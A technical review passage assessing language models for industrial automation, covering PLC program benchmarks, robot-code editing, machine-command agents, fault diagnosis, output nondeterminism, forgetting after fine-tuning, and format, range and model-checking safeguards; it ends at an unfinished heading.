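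Zhou and colleagues report far lower scores for Structured Text. They checked each program's interface and required properties, and none of the seven models they tested had extra training on controller code. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, passed 12 of the 31 Structured Text tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model specialised in general programming, passed nine, more than the general-purpose Qwen3-32B (seven) or the much larger GLM-4.7 (six). The other three models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, passed three each. One task is worth more than three percentage points, so the ranking is approximate, but the results suggest that specialising in code can make up for a large difference in size.

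Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters scored 70% in one benchmark, while Qwen3 with 32 billion scored 23% in the other. The gap is partly because Qwen3.6 is newer and partly because the benchmarks use different tasks and checks.

### Running the program in a simulated plant

CycleBench has no machine in the loop, so it can miss programs that send the right commands in the right order but fail because the equipment has not finished the previous step. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer than the program allows, the lift goes up without the workpiece. A correct program waits for a sensor to confirm the grip.

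PLCWorld catches such errors by connecting the program to a simulated plant. After each scan, the simulator moves the devices and workpieces according to the program's outputs, then uses the plant's new state to set the sensor readings for the next scan. Kim and colleagues built the 100 tasks from patterns in 2,201 industrial project files and related documents. Half the tasks involve moving devices into position and half involve handling material. Each task runs under several conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, for a total of 473 cases.

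A task's difficulty depends on how much the program has to coordinate. An easy task involves a single function, such as picking up one product. A medium task links several functions within one job. In a hard task, independent jobs share equipment or space, such as when assembly, inspection and rework all use the same rotating table.

Each case gets two separate scores. It counts as a success if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline, with the required steps in the required order. It counts as a safety violation if the program breaks a stated rule at any point, for instance by making a prohibited movement or starting a device before its interlock (the condition that must hold first) is met. The two rates are:

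success rate = successful cases / all cases

violation rate = cases with at least one violation / cases in which the program ran

A program can finish the job after swinging an arm through a forbidden area, or can stand still and fail without breaking any rule. One combined score would hide the difference. Each model wrote three programs per task, without tools, feedback or a second attempt. GPT-5.5, in its version of April 2026, had these results:

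| Tasks | Success rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Motion, easy | 73.3% | 1.7% |
| Motion, medium | 75.6% | 7.1% |
| Motion, hard | 16.0% | 65.1% |
| Material handling, easy | 97.8% | 0% |
| Material handling, medium | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Material handling, hard | 27.9% | 32.2% |

Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, 84.09% of medium ones and 24.51% of hard ones. Hard motion tasks average 128 input and output signals, compared with nine for easy ones, so the model has to track far more signals as well as coordinate more. Kim and colleagues therefore do not attribute the whole drop to coordination.

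The violation rate can mislead because it leaves out programs that never ran. GPT-4o had no violations on easy motion tasks, but it succeeded in only 8% of them. Across the benchmark, only 219 of GPT-4o's 1,419 cases reached the simulated plant, because most of its programs failed an initial check on format and signals. Some programs that succeeded also broke safety rules. This happened in 71 of 758 successful cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and in 16 of 889 for GPT-5.5.

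GPT-4o's score also depended heavily on the benchmark. It passed almost 73% of CycleBench with a plain prompt, but 2% of PLCWorld. Formatting explains a large part of that gap, and formatting is what fine-tuning teaches best, so a tuned small model might well get more of its programs into the simulated plant. But only 31 of the 219 GPT-4o cases that got there succeeded, so learning the format would not have solved most of the problem.

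Successful compilation was again weak evidence that a program was correct and safe. Kim and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 inside adapted versions of four workflows that add retrieval, compilers or formal checks, and found no consistent improvement. In the two workflows where they could count the cases whose final program compiled, 40% to 44% of those cases still ended in failure, a safety violation or both.

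There are good reasons to take PLCWorld seriously as a test. Reference programs succeeded without a violation in all 473 cases, and each of 542 deliberately faulty programs triggered the rule it was meant to break. Four practitioners reviewed the tasks, and Kim and colleagues revised 18 of them in response. However, nobody has compared the simulated plant with measurements on real equipment, and the simulation leaves out contact forces and deformation, so a good score would not show that a program is safe to load onto a machine.

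### Editing robot programs with no training

Much everyday work consists of adapting existing programs, which is easier than writing one from a description, and a smaller firm may be able to do it with a general model and no training. Fares ran the RAPID experiment with Llama 3.1 70B at AKE Technologies, which builds assembly and test systems and often reuses robot code from earlier projects. AKE couldn't use a hosted model because its programs are trade secrets, but a four-bit version of Llama can run on one data-centre graphics card.

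The prompts contained the company's coding rules and a few worked examples. The test covered 1,720 short movement routines from past projects. Because AKE writes its routines to a strict standard, Fares could build a checker that parses each edited routine and looks for missing or unintended changes.

The model wrote ten answers for every request, and the headline accuracy counts a request as solved if at least one of the ten passed the checker. The share of requests for which all ten passed is much lower:

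| Edit, with English prompts | At least one of ten correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| Change an argument | 99.4% | 74.1% |
| Add an offset | 92.0% | 39.9% |
| Reverse a routine | 83.7% | 52.9% |

The first column is a fair measure of a system that includes the checker, since software can discard bad answers and query the model again until one passes. Without the checker, an engineer would receive the model's first answer, which would be less dependable. When the prompts were in German, the share of requests with ten correct answers fell to 19% for offsets and 28% for reversals.

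The model's errors in reversing routines mostly involved the robot's home position. AKE's rules call for an extra intermediate movement when the robot leaves home but not when it returns, so reversing a routine means adding or removing that movement as well as changing the order of the steps. The model often failed to add or remove it.

The need for a checker weakens the case for using a language model here. If a firm can write exact rules for a correct edit, it can probably also write ordinary, deterministic software to make the edit. Fares acknowledges this but argues that writing prompts and checking rules takes less programming expertise than building a tool that rewrites code, and that the model copes better with old code that departs from the standard. AKE's own developers doubted that automating such simple edits would save them much time.

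The checker also reads the code without running it, so no simulated or real robot ran the edited routines. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a system that writes RAPID programs with a language model and retrieval, then runs them in RobotStudio, ABB's simulator. The simulation revealed suction cups releasing at the wrong height and target positions the arm could not reach, which checks on the code alone had missed. Those were new programs for a pick-and-place cell, though, and an edit to one speed setting has fewer ways to go wrong.

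### The test that is still missing

Neither CycleBench nor PLCWorld includes a small model tuned for controller code, and no 2026 preprint appears to run such a model's programs and score their behaviour. Zhou and colleagues tuned several Qwen models with LoRA, but put the experiment in a supplement and give no results from it in the main paper. According to Kersting and Benndorf's summary, the tuned models that Glick and colleagues built for sequential function charts produced valid syntax in 75% to 94% of cases, which again measures the code's form rather than its behaviour. Kersting and Benndorf, who also worked on the Mitsubishi study, wrote in 2026 that judging whether code works takes either expert review or hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a real controller runs the program against a simulated machine.

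Kang and colleagues' tuned small model reproduced 67% of ladder diagrams exactly. This is the closest thing to a behavioural result for such a model, since a program identical to a working one also works. The share of correct programs could be higher, because a different program may do the same job.

Of 100 programs the Mitsubishi model wrote, 86 compiled, but the number that were correct can only be roughly guessed. In CycleBench, about 86% of the programs that compiled also worked. In the Siemens study by Haag and colleagues, GPT-4 approved a little over half of the tuned model's compiled programs. Applied to the 86 programs, these ratios would give between 48 and 74 correct ones. Users' complaints about incoherent logic suggest the lower end. Both ratios come from other tasks and dialects, so the real number could lie outside the range.

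Testing whether the programs do what was requested would not take much work. GX Works3 can simulate the controller, and the researchers already have the 100 requests and the programs. An engineer who knows what the machine should do would have to write test inputs and expected outputs for each request. GPT-5's programs could go through the same tests.

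## Accuracy in running machines and reading plant records

A machine command is easier to score than a program because it is a single function call that either matches the right call or does not. Xia, Jazdi and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart ran the main test of this kind in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (2024). They connected language models to a small production system with a storage station, conveyors and a robot arm. The study is one of five in Xia's 2026 dissertation.

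### From a sensor event to a command

A language model can't do much with a controller's raw signals, so software first translates them into text. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 can mean that a motor has started, a workpiece is on its way, or a delivery job has begun. Engineers write rules in advance that turn such changes into short, time-stamped sentences in a shared event log. A manager model splits a request into subtasks. Other models each operate one station and receive only the events that concern it.

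Suppose a carrier arrives at conveyor C1. The proximity sensor BG56 detects it, and the log gains a line with the time, 12:04:23, and the statement that BG56 detects a carrier at the infeed of C1. The software for the storage station then puts together a prompt with these parts:

- the model's role, which is to operate the storage station
- the station's sensors and actuators, and where they are
- the functions the model may call, such as one that runs conveyor C1 in a given direction for a given time
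- a standard operating procedure, which is a written instruction for normal operation
- the recent events

The model replies with a short reason and a command. Here the reason is that a carrier is at the entrance and should go to the pick-and-place point. The command, `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)`, runs the belt forward for 13 seconds. An engineer can check the reason, which also gives the model more to learn from during fine-tuning because the training loss covers both the reason and the command.

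The operating procedure performs some of the functions of a control program, and an engineer can change it by rewriting a few sentences. If the procedure doesn't cover an event, the model has to work out a response from the rest of the prompt.

Recordings of a person operating the equipment by hand supplied 100 cases, each with a full prompt and the expected reply. In 68 of them the model only has to follow the procedure. In the other 32 something unexpected happens. A command counts as correct if it matches the reference command. The scores before and after fine-tuning were:

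| Model | All cases, untuned | All cases, tuned | Unexpected events, untuned | Unexpected events, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 95% | 50% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 96% | 3% | 91% |
| Qwen2 72B (tuned with LoRA) | 70% | 66% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 65% | 97% | 69% | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29% | 45% | 19% | 9% |

All of these models were available by mid-2024, and several newer generations have replaced them, so the table does not show which model to choose today.

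Untuned GPT-4o got all 68 routine cases right, and all 19 of its errors were on unexpected events. Llama 3 8B failed almost half of the routine cases even though its prompt included the procedure. Qwen2 7B handled 22 unexpected events correctly, compared with 13 for GPT-4o. This difference is hard to explain and may be due to chance, given the small sample.

The table also shows that large models can be fine-tuned. OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service for GPT-4o, so the fair comparison for the tuned Qwen2 7B is the tuned GPT-4o, which made no mistakes.

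### Training cases as test cases

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers apparently tested the tuned models on the same 100 cases they used to train them. Xia and colleagues describe one dataset used for both training and testing, and report no held-out set. A database that stored the 100 prompts with their replies would also score 100%. The gains show that a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can learn 100 cases, but not how it would handle new ones. The scores on unexpected events are the least informative, because the models had apparently already trained on the right responses.

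The researchers reasonably wanted to know whether a model could learn the machine's routine, but routine cases are the weakest reason to use a language model because an ordinary PLC program can already handle them. Xia distinguishes automation that follows fixed rules in a predictable environment from systems that can respond to conditions nobody planned for. A language model is worth using only if it handles unexpected events or makes the system easier to reconfigure.

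A separate experiment by the same group suggests that small models would lose more accuracy on new cases than large ones. It used k-fold cross-validation, which divides the cases into groups, trains on all but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each group. Larger models overfitted less than smaller ones and lost less of their earlier knowledge. The group calls these results limited and gives no scores. If they hold, the tuned scores of 96% and 100% understate the gap between Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o in real use. The 100 cases are already grouped by scenario, so a better test would hold whole scenarios out of training.

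Fine-tuning also made some models worse. The researchers lacked the graphics-card capacity to fully fine-tune Qwen2 72B, so they used LoRA instead, and the model's score fell by four points. They tried LoRA on no other model in the table, so the settings may have caused the drop, especially since other researchers found that LoRA works well on small datasets. Full fine-tuning improved Mixtral's routine commands but halved its score on unexpected events. After full fine-tuning, the smaller Mistral 7B repeated text and could not produce usable commands.

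Xia and colleagues don't recommend letting any model with less than 100% accuracy control the equipment directly. One wrong command can stop the line, and errors add up over the steps of a job. They suggest an assistant that proposes the next action for a person to approve.

### Maintenance advice from untuned models

Harbola and Purwar (2025), in *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)*, built an assistant that turns vibration readings into a repair plan. A damaged bearing vibrates at characteristic frequencies that depend on which part is damaged. The software converts the readings to text, and a language model names the likely fault and its severity. The software then retrieves passages from maintenance manuals and the web, and a model writes the recommendations. The assistant recommended immediately shutting down the machine, replacing the bearing and inspecting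 the housing when there were strong signs of a damaged outer ring, and lubricating the bearing and checking it again in two weeks when there were weak signs of a damaged ball.

The researchers ran each model 30 times with the same prompts, manuals and faults. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Model | Accuracy score | Overall score | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (hosted) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 2.4 s |
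| Gemini 1.5 Pro (hosted) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 s |
| Llama 3.1 Ultra, 253B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 83 s |
| Llama 3.1 Nano, 8B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 s |
| Llama 3.1 Nano, 4B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 s |

The untuned small models were much faster than the 253-billion-parameter model but less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a hosted model, was faster and more accurate than all of them. The 4B small model took longer than the 8B one, so speed must depend on more than model size.

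GPT-4 scored the advice on depth, relevance and whether it contained specific actions. No technician checked whether the recommended repairs were right. Harbola and Purwar also claim 40% to 60% shorter repair times, but their experiment tested only model answers and included no repairs. They expect fine-tuning on past breakdowns to close much of the gap, but they didn't test this.

### Reading forms and extracting facts

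Tuned small models have done best on narrow reading tasks, where the input has a familiar form and the answer is short. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reading the payee, amount, date and bank from pictures of synthetic bank cheques. The task resembles reading delivery notes or inspection sheets, though the cheques have nothing to do with factories. The researchers, from the American insurer John Hancock, trained on 2,998 cheques and tested on 750 others with different backgrounds, names, amounts and dates.

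They report F1, a score that combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Dates show why a score needs both precision and recall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to copy every string on a cheque that looked like a date, so its recall was 0.99 but its precision was only 0.31, giving an F1 of 0.47. GPT-4.1 made the same kind of mistake less often, and five changes to its prompt, including worked examples, raised its accuracy on dates by only two points. The tuned small models learned to copy only the relevant date.

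| Model | F1, all fields | Cheques with all four fields right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, tuned | 0.985 | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, tuned | 0.983 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.928 | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untuned | 0.921 | 50.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.909 | 45.4% |

The third column matters more to someone who files the results. Even the best model got at least one field wrong on one cheque in nine. The table also shows how much the base model contributed, since the untuned 7B model almost matched GPT-5 on F1 and got more whole cheques right.

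In a second test, the models read 36 fields from synthetic insurance forms. The two tuned Qwen models got 92.7% of the fields right and GPT-4.1 got 76.8%. The researchers also compared GPT-4.1 with a tuned 500-million-parameter model by type of field. Both scored about 93% on names, addresses and other structured text, within a point of each other. On the nine checkbox fields, the small model scored 99% and GPT-4.1 scored 48%. The small model had learned how these particular boxes worked from training on 4,000 forms, which accounts for nearly all of its lead.

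The same training made the models fragile. Patel and colleagues tested four of the tuned models on 400 Indian-style cheques, which came from other banks and put the day before the month. The 3B model's F1 fell from 0.983 to 0.593. It returned the same date, 06/05/2024, for all 400 cheques, which the researchers attribute to training data in which every cheque was dated 2024. Two models with fewer than a billion parameters scored almost zero. A 2.2B model did best, at 0.788, but the same architecture got only 29% of fields right when trained on the insurance forms. The researchers didn't test the hosted models on the Indian cheques, so the results don't show whether a large model would have done better. In a plant, a new supplier's delivery note could cause the same sort of failure.

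Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, studied relation extraction, which isn't an industrial task either. The model receives a sentence with two marked names and must state how they are related, for example that a person works for a company. A plant might use this to identify from a maintenance note which part failed on which machine. The researchers tuned five small models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters in 30 configurations and tested them on public datasets of news, encyclopedia text, biographies and fiction.

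On the seven general datasets, GPT-5.4 averaged an F1 of 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66, while a tuned model with only 0.5 billion parameters reached 0.83. The 0.5B model had two worked examples in its prompt, but these don't explain its lead, since a tuned 3B model scored 0.82 without any. The large models ran at their default reasoning settings and received the list of allowed labels but no examples, which are the first thing an engineer would try adding. Part of the gap may also come from labelling conventions, since only an exact match with the dataset's own label counted as correct, and the small models had trained on up to 200,000 labelled sentences. Few plants have a comparable number of labelled records.

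Size made little difference once the models were tuned. Within the Qwen2.5 family, going from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters did not improve results on the general datasets. RoBERTa, an older text classifier with 125 million parameters that picks from a fixed list of labels and can't write text, did just as well after training, scoring 0.83. A plant that only needs to sort text into known categories may not need a generative language model of any size.

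The study also found that average F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.37 when models of under a billion parameters were tuned with two examples in each prompt and then tested without them. Two of the 30 configurations failed outright. One wrote reasoning where the label should have been and scored zero, and the other used labels from the wrong datasets and scored 0.28. On the biographical dataset, about 23% of the test examples also appeared word for word in the training data. Without them, the best small model and GPT-5.4 each lost only 1 to 1.5 points of F1, so the lead on that dataset didn't come from the duplicates.

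### Diagnosing faults

Ordinary statistical software is the strongest competitor to a language model for faults that show up in sensor readings. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 held-out runs of a simulated chemical plant. Each model received a numerical summary of the run and a description of the plant's variables and possible faults, and had to choose one of six diagnoses. The models were right 64.7% of the time on average, compared with 83.3% for a logistic regression, a simple classifier that Kim had fitted to earlier runs.

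Kim then gave the language models the classifier's answer along with the data. Their accuracy rose to 77.4%, still below that of the classifier alone. In 295 of the 1,050 diagnoses, the classifier was right and the language model on its own had been wrong. The language model still gave a wrong answer in 140 of these after seeing the right one. In another 99 diagnoses, the language model on its own had been right and the classifier was wrong, and the language model switched to the classifier's wrong answer in 15 of them.

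The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the classifier's answer as a prior and not as physical evidence, but an explicit instruction to weigh the two sources didn't remove the deficit. Kim deliberately picked a classifier that made enough errors to study disagreements, so it wasn't the best possible one. On this evidence, a plant with labelled sensor data should let a classifier make the diagnosis and use the language model to explain it or find the right page of the manual. Kim didn't tune any of the language models, so the test doesn't show how a tuned small one would do with the same readings.

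FailureSensorIQ, from IBM Research, tests models on questions a technician might ask. Its 2,667 multiple-choice questions cover ten kinds of equipment, such as pumps, turbines and transformers. A typical question is which sensor is most relevant to a winding fault in an electric motor. In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, Damarla and Zhu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with QLoRA on 2,133 of the questions and tested it on the other 534.

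| Method | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 88.0% | 43.1% |
| Search for similar training questions, no language model | 73.4% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untuned | 55.4% | 15.2% |

The second row shows how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. A program that uses no language model, and only scores each option by its similarity to training questions, answered almost three quarters correctly. This is a likely result of a random split, because many questions deal with the same machine and the same faults. The tuned model's 88% is therefore probably a better measure of its accuracy on familiar questions than on new equipment.

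Damarla and Zhu altered the questions by shuffling the options, changing their labels, rewording the text and adding wrong options. The tuned model's score fell by half but stayed well ahead of the other models' scores. On a second, harder set of alterations, it fell to 40.8%. They tested no large model, so their results show the effect of tuning but not how the tuned model compares with a hosted one.

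Kumar, Amin and colleagues at Hitachi (2025), in *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, trained a 3B Llama model on car repair, first on 206 million tokens of text about cars and then on question-and-answer examples. They tested it on 876 multiple-choice questions from practice material for mechanics' certification exams, after removing overlaps with the training data. The model answered 45.3% correctly, against 36.5% for the standard version of the same model. With four options per question, guessing would give 25%.

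Training raised the score by nine points, but choosing a better base model would have gained almost as much, since the untuned Phi-3.5-mini, at 3.8B, scored 43.8% and an untuned 8B Llama scored 46.9%. The tuned model was more stable. When the researchers rewrote the questions to put the options in the text without letters, it scored 38.3%, while Phi-3.5-mini fell to 23.4%. Still, the tuned model got more than half of the exam wrong, which is too unreliable for a mechanic. The researchers tested no large hosted model. The training took about 310 GPU-hours, and using a larger model to expand the text beforehand took about 5,400.

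Fine-tuning gives clearer results when the facts are already in the prompt and the model only has to write them up. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B model that turns evidence about a fault in rotating machinery into a written report. The tuned model invented no quantities in 200 held-out cases, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. It needed a prompt of 28 tokens, compared with about 1,100 for the untuned model's full set of eight rules. The test compared it only with untuned versions of the same model.

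Work orders and alarm lists are among the most common plant records, but there is little public evidence on how accurately language models read them. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with labelling wind turbine work orders and calls the use of modern language models there under-explored. There seems to be no public test of a tuned small model on held-out alarm messages. A plant could run its own test on closed work orders, in which technicians have often recorded the cause and the repair. It would train the small model on orders up to a certain date and test it on later ones, which would include new faults and wording. It would also test a large model, with a few retrieved examples in its prompt, on the same later orders.

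## How tuned small models fail, and the checks placed around them

A held-out score measures how often a model is right on work that resembles the test. People who call a model reliable often also mean that it gives the same output for the same input, copes sensibly with unfamiliar input, and gives some warning when its answer may be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which compares how safety-critical industries define reliability, makes a similar division and treats these properties as independent of raw capability. A model can therefore improve on one and get worse on another, as often happens with fine-tuning. In some tests, fine-tuning has raised accuracy on the trained task by 50 points, but it can also remove much of a model's ability to handle anything else.

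### Small error rates over long jobs

In the Stuttgart test, the best tuned small model chose the right command 97% of the time. A machine job is a chain of such commands. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that n steps all succeed is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
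| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To finish 95% of 20-step jobs, a model must get each step right about 99.74% of the time. A plant would need nearly 1,200 test cases in a row without an error to be 95% confident that a model meets that rate, and the Stuttgart dataset has 100.

The formula is a rough guide, because errors cluster. A model that mishandles one kind of step will probably mishandle it every time, so some jobs always fail and others never do. The formula also assumes that nothing catches the mistakes. If a check stops two thirds of the wrong commands and the model gets those right on a second attempt, accuracy per step rises from 97% to 99%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps correctly rises from 54% to 82%.

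### Same input, different output

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a language model's choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but on a shared server they often don't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

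The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then builds on a different token.

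Once the researchers had rewritten the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed a test run with Qwen3-8B from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models, so a plant with its own server can choose repeatability over speed. With a hosted model, the batch depends on other customers' requests, and only the provider can change how the server handles it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that answers also changed with the number and type of graphics cards, most of all in reasoning models, so a plant should rerun its tests after replacing a card.

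Studies of repeatability by model size seem to contradict each other. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, sent financial requests 16 times each at temperature zero. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave identical output every time. On questions about documents, Llama 3.3 70B gave identical output in 12 of 16 runs and GPT-OSS-120B in two. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, found larger models more consistent. They asked multiple-choice questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.3 and called a question consistent if at least nine answers matched. Three small models were consistent on 53% to 79% of questions, and three models of 50 to 80 billion parameters on 96% to 99%.

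Temperature probably explains most of the conflict. At temperature zero the model always picks the top token, however narrow its lead. At higher temperatures the size of the lead matters, and small models seem to have narrower leads. The Thinking Machines fix made a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS perfectly repeatable, so Khatchadourian and Franco go too far when they blame GPT-OSS's result on its scale and advise against large models for regulated work. GPT-OSS also writes reasoning tokens, which give rounding errors more chances to change the output.

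A small model run on site at temperature zero is the easiest set-up to make repeatable, but its outputs can still vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 9% of runs with Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, compared with 24% for the hosted GPT-4o mini. When the researchers altered the prompts slightly, the figures rose to 27% and 57%.

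Repeatability also depends on whether one compares final decisions or the tool calls that led to them. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 the same simulated finance cases three times each. Their final decisions agreed 94% to 95% of the time, but the full sequence of tool calls, including the values passed to each tool, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In one case Claude searched the repair history with two slightly different terms. One found nothing and the other found a record of 50 earlier cases, yet all three runs ended in the same decision. Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, repeated every call exactly, but on an easier workflow that always used the same four tools.

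The same weakness appears across providers. Yagubyan (2026) tested six models in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* and measured an average agreement of 0.87 for the choice and order of tools, but 0.69 for the values passed to them. On a conveyor, that would mean calling the right function with a different number of seconds.

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. BioMistral 7B, a medical model that Pinhanez and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.3, gave consistent answers to about three quarters of the exam questions, and about two thirds of those answers were wrong.

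### What fine-tuning removes

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 tuned models with the models they came from. On average, the tuned models scored 33.2 points lower on general skills, such as following instructions and answering questions about a text.

Three of the 19 models estimated the nutritional content of meals from a description. They recognised 98.8% of requests unrelated to food as off-topic before tuning, and 22.6% after. One replied to "Hello, world!" with a figure for carbohydrates. This kind of failure is dangerous in a plant because the reply has the right format and gives no hint of a problem. A model tuned on alarms from a packaging line could assign a fault code to a message from the heating system in the same way. The cheque reader that returned one date for 400 foreign cheques also failed like this.

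Small models may forget more than large ones when fine-tuned, but the evidence is mixed. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a small model whose original training has nearly filled its capacity may have to overwrite old knowledge to learn new information. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent link between model size and forgetting, although small models lost more of a few skills, such as citing sources.

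Training settings affect how much of its general skill a model keeps after fine-tuning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to choose tools and fill in their arguments, a task close to issuing machine commands. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of examples per step. A gentler setting scored one point lower on the new task than an aggressive one but kept nine points more of the model's general skills. With Llama 3.1 8B on a different task, a gentler setting beat the aggressive one on the new task and lost almost none of the model's general skills.

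Developers usually choose the settings that score best on the new task, which in the first case would have meant choosing the damaging one. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring general skills as well, either by adding the two scores or by limiting how far general skills may drop. The same applies to retraining. When they trained a model on science questions and then on tool calls, aggressive settings in the second round erased much of what it had learned in the first, while gentler ones preserved it. A plant that adds a second controller family to its model runs the same risk.

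Tang and colleagues propose a fix that needs no training. The tuned model answers first, then the untuned parent model receives the request and that answer and writes the final reply. Recognition of requests unrelated to food returned to 98.0%. The average error of the nutrition estimates was 18.4, compared with 16.4 for the tuned models and 35.3 for the parents alone. Every request needs a second pass. A plant that has trained a LoRA adapter already has the parent in memory, because the parent is the same model with the adapter switched off.

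### Signs of doubt

A model that is sometimes wrong is more useful if it signals when its answers may be unreliable. Tuned models do this poorly, partly because their training examples usually include none where the right reply is to decline.

Asking a model the same question several times gives some warning of wrong answers. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, another model in the tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, answered 70% of medical exam questions correctly at a temperature of 0.7. On the 60% of questions where its answers were consistent, 79% were right. Accepting only the consistent answers would raise accuracy by nine points and send the other 40% of questions to a person. With BioMistral the method would have made the results worse, so a plant has to test it on its own task first.

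The method also conflicts with repeatability, because at temperature zero all ten answers would normally match, whatever their quality. If a plant has the computing time, it could take the answer it uses at temperature zero and run a few extra passes at a higher temperature to look for disagreement.

### Checks on a single command

Because none of these weaknesses goes away completely, plants need software between the model and the machine. The simplest check blocks any token that would break a fixed format as the model writes, so the output is always a well-formed command or a completed form. This prevents stray comments and half-finished replies, but it doesn't check the content. The cheque reader's repeated date, for example, was in the correct format. If the format allows only commands, a model will produce one even when it has no good option, so the format needs an entry such as "no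 action, call the operator".

A list of permitted commands stops the model from calling functions that don't exist or that its station has no reason to use. It can still allow a command at the wrong time, for example running a conveyor forward when the next station is full. Engineers can attach conditions to each command, such as a sensor reading that shows free space, but someone has to write each condition as ordinary control logic.

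Range limits cap the numbers in a command, which vary more from run to run than its other parts. If a belt should run for 13 seconds and the limit is 20, the software blocks a command for 130 seconds but still allows an incorrect one for 8 seconds.

### Checks on a whole program

A compiler finds syntax errors, undeclared variables and mismatched types, but about one compiled program in seven in CycleBench still gave wrong outputs.

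Simulation runs the program on chosen inputs and checks its outputs against the expected ones. It catches errors in logic and timing, but only on those inputs. *Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026) measured how much this can miss. In the study, Anthropic's Claude reconstructed 47 PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs, as a plant might do after losing the source code. Of the reconstructions, 43 reproduced the recording exactly over 4,000 scans. On fresh random inputs, 25 of 45 matched the original program exactly. On inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault, only 12 of 47 did. One reconstructed pulse generator matched its recording on every scan but agreed with the original on only 13% of scans on new inputs.

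For the 31 programs that had done imperfectly on the rare cases, Chang and Khan gave a fresh copy of the model just one more recording that included such cases. Agreement on other rare cases it had not seen rose from 80% to 98%. Recordings of normal production are therefore weak tests, and an hour spent listing unusual situations is probably more useful than another week of logs.

With model checking, the engineer doesn't have to choose inputs. The engineer writes a property, for example that the press never closes while the guard door is open. PLCverif, an open tool, translates the program and the property into a mathematical model, and a model checker such as nuXmv examines the states the program can reach. The checker proves the property, finds a sequence of inputs that violates it, or stops without an answer.

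PLCverif often fails to reach a verdict. *SemaPLC* tested it on 1,293 generated programs. The tool reached a verdict on 76% of the properties for programs without timers or decimal numbers, and on 87% for programs with decimal numbers. It reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties for the 32 programs with on-delay timers, which delay an output after a signal arrives and are common in machine programs.

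The properties can also be wrong. When PLC engineers audited the 117 public tasks used in *SemaPLC*, they found defects in the test criteria of 43, including wrong constants and contradictions. Model checking also can't find violations of rules that were never specified.

### Approval by an engineer

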